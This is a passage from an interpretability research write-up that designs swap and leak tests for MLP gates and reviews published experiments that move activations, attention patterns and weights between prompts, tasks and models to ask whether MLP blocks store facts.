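Low overlap doesn't rule out storage either, since the model may store the same fact in several places. Garcia and colleagues' construction spreads every fact over all the neurons, so many different selections of neurons could retain enough of each fact to produce the answer. But random masks would then do nearly as well as fitted ones, and retention would measure little.

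### A leak of zero when the facts are in the weights

Suppose m_B contains a neuron that writes "French" and has the activation

`ReLU(x_France + x_language - 1)`

The neuron's activation is 1 on a prompt for the language of France and 0 on a prompt for its capital. The mask leaves the neuron on, but the capital prompt doesn't activate it, so the leak is zero even though the neuron stores the association.

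Neutral prompts such as "France:" reduce this problem because they don't cue the capital, which would compete with the language. The experimenter can leave all attention heads on, apply either m_B or random MLP gates, and measure how much higher the model scores "French" than the languages of other countries. Checking only the top answer would miss smaller effects, since a model might continue "France:" in many ways.

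But a neutral prompt wouldn't activate the neuron above either, because x_language is still 0. Such a prompt can reveal facts that the model retrieves from the country's name alone. Meng and colleagues' tracing suggests that this retrieval sometimes happens before the model reads the question. To test for facts that also depend on the question, the experimenter can give the model prompts about languages while keeping the attention gates for capitals. If m_B then produces more correct languages than random MLP gates do, m_B selects something needed to name languages.

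A leak of zero means little until the experimenter has shown that the test can detect a stored fact. The simplest way to show this is to plant a fact and test for it. For example, the experimenter could use Meng and colleagues' editing method to make one MLP block associate France with Korean, then fit m_B again and run the leak test. If "Korean" doesn't appear, the test is too insensitive for a null result to count against storage. Planting several facts, in different layers and at different strengths, would show roughly what the test can detect.

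Planted facts may be easier to find than natural ones, because the edit is strong enough to change the model's answer and its key doesn't require a question about languages. A neutral prompt could therefore retrieve the planted fact but miss a natural fact that the model retrieves only when asked about languages.

A positive leak is also ambiguous. Suppose a neuron in m_B adds an offset that turns any country's vector into the vector for its language, and that it stays active when the prompt asks for a capital. The model may output "French" for France and "Polish" for Poland, although the neuron stores neither pair. The leak shows that the MLP selection favours the language task, but it doesn't show that the selection contains a list of languages. Storage would be a better explanation if removing one small group of neurons stopped the leak for France but not for Poland.

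### Shared answers and answers in the prompt

The two tasks need answers that the experimenter can tell apart. The capital of Luxembourg is Luxembourg, and one of its languages is Luxembourgish. If both names begin with the same token, a score based on the first token can't distinguish a correct capital from a leak. The test should exclude such countries.

Frequent answers can create a false leak. Many countries have Spanish as their main language, so a damaged model that often says "Spanish" would get a positive leak score without using the country's name. To correct for this, the experimenter can reassign the languages to countries at random and measure how often the answers still match. Only a match rate above that suggests that the answer depends on the country.

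Retention is hard to measure on context tasks because attention can often solve them by copying. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 with A's gates, 0.88 with random gates and 0.89 after the swap (again invented). Retention is then 0.01/0.02, or 0.50, but different results on one or two prompts could change it completely. The experimenter should decide in advance how large the gap between matched and random accuracy must be for retention to be meaningful. Prompts can still include worked examples about other countries, as long as none of them gives the answer.

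### Damage from unusual combinations

A swap creates combinations of active components that the model never had in training. The Alignment Forum post *Input swap graphs* calls the resulting values "chimera" activations when they occur in neither original run. These values could disrupt later layers even if m_B contains every neuron needed for the capitals task, so low retention is weak evidence that the MLP neurons are specific to their task.

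The wrong answers help identify damage. If accuracy is 0.42 and the model answers with a language on 31% of prompts, the remaining 27% of answers are something else. If it answers with a language on only 5%, the remainder is 53%. If most of these remaining answers are other capitals, such as "Rome" for France, the model still does the task but has lost or mixed up the country. If they are mostly "the" or unrelated tokens, the swap may have damaged the model more generally, or it may have removed neurons that suppress common words.

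In patching experiments with two possible answers, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a changed answer only if the two options together still have a probability of at least 0.30. A swap test could similarly set a minimum total probability for all capitals and languages, and report separately how many prompts fall below it. Dropping those prompts without reporting them would make a swap look less destructive than it was.

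The experimenter can also measure how well the model predicts ordinary text with each set of gates. This comparison is imperfect because gates fitted for capitals may worsen predictions on other text even when they work well for capitals. But if the model does much worse with the swapped gates than with either task's own pair, a bad combination is a plausible reason for low retention.

The table shows how to interpret the main outcomes, assuming both tasks work with their own gates. "Low leak" means the leak is low on both capital and neutral prompts.

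| Outcome | Reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| High retention, low leak, and the test detects planted facts | The two tasks' MLP selections are largely interchangeable | Shared neurons may store the capitals, and the language facts may need a question to activate them |
| High retention, low leak, but the test misses planted facts | The selections are largely interchangeable, but the leak result has no weight | Whether m_B favours language answers at all |
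| High retention, with a leak on neutral prompts | m_B supports capitals and also favours languages when the prompt doesn't ask for a capital | Whether the languages come from stored pairs or a shared offset |
| Low retention, high leak | m_B favours the language task strongly enough to override some requests for capitals | Whether it supplies stored answers or a different operation |
| Low retention, low leak, while swaps between separate fits of task A work well | m_B probably lacks something specific to capitals | Whether the missing part is a set of facts or an operation, and how much general damage contributes |
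| Low retention, low leak, and swaps between separate fits of task A also fail | The gates work only in the combinations in which they were fitted | Whether capitals and languages need different MLP neurons |
| Random gates do nearly as well as A's own | The task depends little on which MLP neurons are on | Whether attention supplies the answer or the MLP blocks spread it over many neurons |
| High retention, but m_text does as well as m_B | Capitals need mainly the neurons that ordinary text also needs | Whether those general neurons store the capitals |

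## What swaps between prompts, tasks and checkpoints have found

Nobody seems to have published a swap test of MLP gates, but researchers have swapped MLP outputs, attention outputs, attention patterns and weights. An early example is Merullo and colleagues' 2023 Poland and China experiment on GPT-2 Medium.

### A vector that works for other countries

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered from 0, and on a prompt about Poland's capital, the logit lens showed "Poland" as the top word after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. Merullo and colleagues saved the output of MLP block 19, then gave the model nonsense text that repeated "table mug free China". When the model was about to write "China" again, they replaced the outputs of MLP blocks 18 to 23 with the saved vector. Replacing a single block did not seem to be enough.

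In this example, "Beijing" became the top word. Across all countries, the correct capital rose from about 10th place to about 3rd on average, and came first 21.3% of the time. A similar vector for capitalising a word brought the right word into first place 53.5% of the time, and one for putting a verb in the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. The capital vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries, and it sometimes produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model never learned some of the less common capitals well.

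The vector could be a generic step from country to capital or a cue that retrieves a fact stored elsewhere. If it is a cue, later MLP blocks can't be supplying the fact, because the experiment replaced all their outputs.

A fixed vector also can't choose between capitals by itself. Leaving aside normalisation and the attention heads in the last six layers, it adds the same amount to a word's score whatever the country. Suppose it adds 5 to every capital and subtracts 3 from every country (all figures invented):

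| Word | Score after "China" | Score with the vector added |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 7 |
| Beijing | 6 | 11 |
| Paris | 2 | 7 |

The vector makes a capital the top-scoring token, but that capital is Beijing rather than Paris only because Beijing already had a higher score. Consistent with this, the correct capital already ranked about 10th out of some 50,000 tokens before the intervention.

The link between China and Beijing therefore probably comes from what was in the stream before layer 18. It may lie in how the model arranges its word vectors, or earlier MLP blocks may have added information about Beijing when they processed "China", as Meng and colleagues' tracing suggests. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it left blocks 0 to 17 in place. One could start by removing the early MLP outputs at "China" and checking whether the vector still promotes "Beijing".

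For capital cities, the main comparison was with the unmodified model, so the results combine the effects of adding the vector and removing six MLP blocks. An experiment with the capitalising vector separates the two. On the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was 41% with all its MLP blocks and 4.5% without the top third of them. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it reduced accuracy to 0%. One constant vector therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing those blocks, which is good evidence that they were applying an operation here rather than looking up an answer for each colour.

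The method transferred only partly to GPT-J, a larger model, where the capitalising vector worked well but the other two had weaker effects. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of this mechanism for relations that are not one-to-one, such as a country's official language, which several countries can share. A model might therefore use an offset for capital cities and some other method for languages. Swapping MLP gates between those two tasks could then fail even if neither set of neurons stores a list of answers.

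In their experiments on context tasks, they removed MLP blocks without replacing them. From BLOOM, they removed the top 24 MLP blocks, which hold 39 billion of the model's 176 billion parameters. When the example in the prompt showed that the answer should be copied exactly, accuracy on the coloured-objects task fell by 17%. When the example showed that the answer needed a capital letter, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%. The two versions of the prompt differ by a single character. The result shows that copying depends little on the upper MLP blocks, but it may still depend on the lower ones, which stayed in place.

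### Swapping one component at a time between prompts

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, moved outputs between prompts that each contained a question, whereas Merullo and colleagues moved a vector into text that set no task. Guo, Du and Chen ran each prompt, replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at the last token with its output on a donor prompt, and let the later layers recompute. They used 500 pairs per task, choosing donors for which the model's confidence and each layer's direct contribution were similar to those on the original prompt.

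They measured the model's preference Y, the score of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, before and after the swap:

`swap effect = average of (Y - Y_swap)² / (2 · variance of Y)`

The swap effect is 0 if swaps change nothing and 1 if the preference after a swap is as unrelated to the original preference as the preference on another random prompt. The same quantity was computed with the output set to zero and subtracted from the swap effect. A positive difference means the wrong content does more harm than no content.

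On factual recall in GPT-2 Small, the first MLP block had the largest swap effect of the 24 components, about four times that of the next largest, attention in layer 9. Three standard measures of importance ranked the block between 9th and 13th. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The swap moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from 1st place to 95th.

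That example is more extreme than most. With matched donors, the preference between the correct and the wrong answer reversed on only 13.2% of prompts. The effect varied between relations, from 0.93 for one to 0.10 or less for half of the 22 with enough prompts to measure.

Other tasks gave different results. When the model had to work out who receives an object, replacing the attention outputs in layers 9 and 10 with those from another prompt did much more harm than zeroing them, with differences of 0.446 and 0.237. Swapping the first MLP block's output did less harm than zeroing it, with a difference of -0.122.

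In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer instead had the largest swap effect on factual recall. Zeroing that layer did even more damage than swapping it, so the swap result doesn't show that the recalled content had moved into attention. The first MLP block still behaved as it had in GPT-2 Small. Its swap effect was 5.37 times its zeroing effect, the highest ratio of any component in either model.

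### Whether the first MLP block only encodes the last word

These results may have a simpler explanation, because the first MLP block comes so early. At the last position, its input is the vector for the last word plus whatever the first attention layer has added. In the Yahoo example, the two prompts end with "by" and "in". The swap may mainly cause later layers to process "by" as if it were "in", which could ruin the answer even if the block stores nothing about Yahoo.

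Guo and colleagues ran a further experiment that bears on this, using donors that shared either the subject or the relation with the original prompt:

| Donor prompt | Swap effect, first MLP block | Swap effect, attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little changed from 0.067 |

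They conclude that the MLP block conveys which relation the prompt is about, and that attention in layer 9 retrieves information about the subject. But prompts about the same relation often end in the same word, so we would expect the same pattern if the block mainly encoded the last word.

The results on the other tasks suggest the same thing. Prompts about who receives an object typically end in "to", so a swap would replace one encoding of "to" with another, whereas zeroing would remove it. This would explain why swapping did less harm than zeroing. Guo and colleagues also tested the model on repeated patterns, where it has to find earlier occurrences of the current word. In one example, swapping the first MLP block moved the correct word from 1st place to 3,408th, and words from the donor prompt took the top places. They set this case aside because the swap effect was above 1, which suggests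 the swap had put the model into an unnatural state. But the result is also roughly what we would expect if the swap had changed which word the model was trying to match.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether later layers use the swapped signal. Holding the late attention and MLP outputs at their original values undid 82% of the swap's effect. Most of this reduction came from holding the late MLP outputs fixed, so the first block's output does not simply pass unchanged to the end. But later layers would also respond to a changed word.

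Guo and colleagues did not match donors on their last word. Settling the matter would require donors that end in the same word but express a different relation, such as "is owned by" and "was written by". If the effect nearly disappeared with such donors, the block would mainly be encoding the word. If it stayed large, the first attention layer must have supplied enough context for the block to represent the relation.

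Even if the block only encodes words, that doesn't clearly support the generic account. Every task would use the block, but its weights might still hold separate information about each word, as a dictionary does. This would not be evidence for or against MLP blocks storing facts such as who owns Yahoo! Tech.

### Donors from another task

Guo and colleagues also gave factual prompts the outputs that the same component had produced on the task about who receives an object:

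| Replacement for the original output | First MLP block | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Prompt from the other task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Average output | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The last two rows come from a rerun in which the matched swaps had slightly smaller effects, 0.170 and 0.038.

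For the MLP block, a donor from the other task was about as harmful as a random factual donor. For attention in layer 9, it was nearly twice as harmful. Both kinds of MLP donor harmed recall about twice as much as noise did, so the MLP outputs were not interchangeable between tasks, which would have given an effect near 0. The comparison shows only that, for this block, changing the task added little to the harm already done by changing the prompt. Again, a different last word could explain it.

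In the same study, Guo and colleagues kept only the first MLP block and the attention in layer 9 at the last position, and set the other 22 components there to zero. GPT-2 Small still chose the correct answer 70.0% of the time in a forced choice, compared with 91.2% when intact. Eleven of its twelve MLP blocks had no output at that position, so much of the information must have come from elsewhere. This fits Meng and colleagues' view that MLP blocks retrieve facts at the subject and attention carries them forward, but it would also fit attention storing the facts.

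### Attention outputs that did not change the computation

In one version of the generic account, attention selects the task. If so, moving the right attention output should change what the model computes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested this on single heads and small groups of heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times.

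In Qwen, questions about clock times looked like a promising case. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on these questions, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds. A classifier could identify the type of question from the heads' outputs. Restoring the most important head's normal output repaired 82% of the damage at the prompt's tokens but only 6% at the answer's tokens, so the head seemed to matter while the model was reading the question.

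Yet this head's output failed to carry addition into a subtraction prompt. The transfer multiplied the probability of the donor's answer by about 3.4, but a control donor that asked for subtraction, like the recipient, multiplied it by about 3.8. The head's output carried something about the donor prompt, but apparently not the instruction to add. Several heads in Llama and Mistral had even less effect, changing log-probability by as little as 0.001.

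The study included two positive controls to check that the method could detect a successful transfer. In the first, a function vector (a direction extracted from prompts with worked examples) raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector succeeded 0% of the time when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison.

The second control used a small transformer that had learned to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation as a compact vector in the residual stream. Changing that vector switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random vector of the same size. No such vector formed in the other two runs, so they provided no test of the method. Neither control shows that the method would detect a task signal in the attention heads of a large model when the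 prompt specifies a different task.

The distinction between filling in a missing task and overriding a stated one also applies to Merullo and colleagues' result. Their nonsense text contained no task, so the capital vector had nothing to override. It might fail on a prompt where the task is to name China's language. A fair comparison of MLP blocks and attention heads would have to move both between prompts with equally clear tasks.

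The study ran its full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and did not include MLP blocks. The results are evidence against these particular heads carrying a portable task instruction, but a larger group of heads, or heads and MLP blocks together, might still carry one.

### A task vector that selects a memorised table

In small models trained on known data, an attention output can select the task very effectively. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, with no label showing which chain was in use. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state, and a transition matrix lists those probabilities. Each chain had ten states.

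When the set was small, the model learned to identify the chain from the sequence so far and predict with that chain's matrix. Gibson and colleagues describe the mechanism as

`task vector = average over i of λ(s_(i-1), s_i)`

`next-state probabilities = ψ(s_n, task vector)`

Here s_i is the state at position i. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The second MLP block then combines the average with the current state s_n to produce the prediction ψ.

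To test this, they took the second attention layer's output from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The model then applied B's transition matrix to the current state in A's sequence. Suppose state 3 usually leads to state 7 in chain A and to state 2 in chain B. If the current state in A's sequence is 3, the model now predicts 2.

The answers followed attention, as one would expect if the MLP blocks were generic compute. But the model had memorised the chains, so their matrices must be somewhere in its weights. The task vector seems to select one of them. Gibson and colleagues found that it mainly encodes how likely each chain is, given the sequence, rather than the transition statistics themselves. Identifying one of 64 chains takes only 6 bits, far fewer than describing a ten-by-ten table of probabilities.

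The second MLP block is the natural place for those tables, because it receives the task vector and the current state. A training experiment by Gibson and colleagues supports this. When they fed the chain's true identity directly into that block during training, models kept memorising with sets about ten times as large before switching to a general method. But this patch moved no MLP weights between models, so it doesn't show which weights hold the tables. The hybrid that Nguyen and colleagues built from models trained on random bit sequences is more direct evidence of MLP storage, because it did move MLP weights.

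The same architecture can solve the task without memorising any chain. With more than about 94 chains in training, the second attention layer learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what had followed them, which works even for chains the model has never seen. With intermediate numbers of chains, up to an estimated 7,000, models first learned this general method and later replaced it with memorisation. A swap experiment on a single checkpoint could therefore find a division of labour that disappears with further training.

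### Moving weights and attention patterns between models

Sun and colleagues transplanted weights from instruction-tuned models into their base versions, mainly in three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They tested six kinds of formatting instruction, such as avoiding commas, adding a title, or writing in all capitals.

The most effective transplants were mostly neurons in early MLP blocks, whereas activation patching on the same task pointed to attention heads in the middle layers. Removing a few of these heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered considerably more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons carry what training added and that the heads collect and route it.

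They also restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one instruction and measured the effect on all six instructions. This is the closest published experiment to exchanging MLP components between tasks. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction they had selected the neurons for, but there was some recovery on the others too. MLP neurons thus seem partly task-specific and partly shared.

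Some of that specificity may come from selection, since neurons chosen for their effect on one instruction should do best on it. The comparison between neurons and heads is also uneven. Sun and colleagues moved all of a neuron's weights but left out each head's key and value weights, because several heads can share them. If training had stored part of the behaviour in those weights, the experiment would have missed it.

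The experiment also doesn't show whether the neurons store content in the sense of facts, because writing in capital letters is a procedure that applies to any text. Selecting neurons by the changes in their gate and input weights identified more effective sets than selecting them by their output weights. Training may therefore have changed when the neurons are active more than what they output, though this comparison doesn't directly test either account.

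*Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) transfers even less, because it swaps attention patterns between two versions of a model while each keeps its own weights. If a behaviour follows the patterns, the two versions must differ in which positions their heads attend to. The cause of that difference could still lie in MLP blocks, because heads compute their patterns from the residual stream, which includes the outputs of earlier MLP blocks.

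### What each exchange leaves open

| What moved | Between what | Account it favours | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late MLP output | A prompt about Poland and nonsense text | Generic compute in late blocks | Earlier MLP blocks may have supplied the link between China and Beijing |
| The first MLP block's output | Factual prompts, and prompts from another task | Neither | No donors with the same last word and a different relation |
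| Outputs of selected attention heads | Questions that require different operations | Weak evidence against single heads selecting the task | No test of MLP blocks, and no proof that the method can detect an override signal in large models |
| A whole attention layer's output | Sequences from different Markov chains | Stored content that attention selects | The patch doesn't show which weights hold the tables |
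| Weights of heads and MLP neurons | Instruction-tuned and base models | A mixed account, with partly task-specific neurons | Instructions are procedures, and key and value weights stayed behind |
| Attention patterns | Two versions of a model | Neither | Earlier MLP blocks help determine the patterns |

The results for late MLP outputs and for Markov chains could both hold in one model, even though they look contradictory. Early or middle MLP blocks could store facts about China, attention could carry them to the end of the prompt, and a late block could apply a general push towards capitals. Merullo and colleagues intervened only on the late blocks, and Gibson and colleagues' models have just two layers, so neither experiment tests the whole sequence.

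The largest gap is that nobody seems to have exchanged MLP weights between language models trained on different invented facts. Nguyen and colleagues moved MLP weights that held known content, but that content was random bits. The MLP weights that Sun and colleagues moved in language models held a way of following instructions, not facts.
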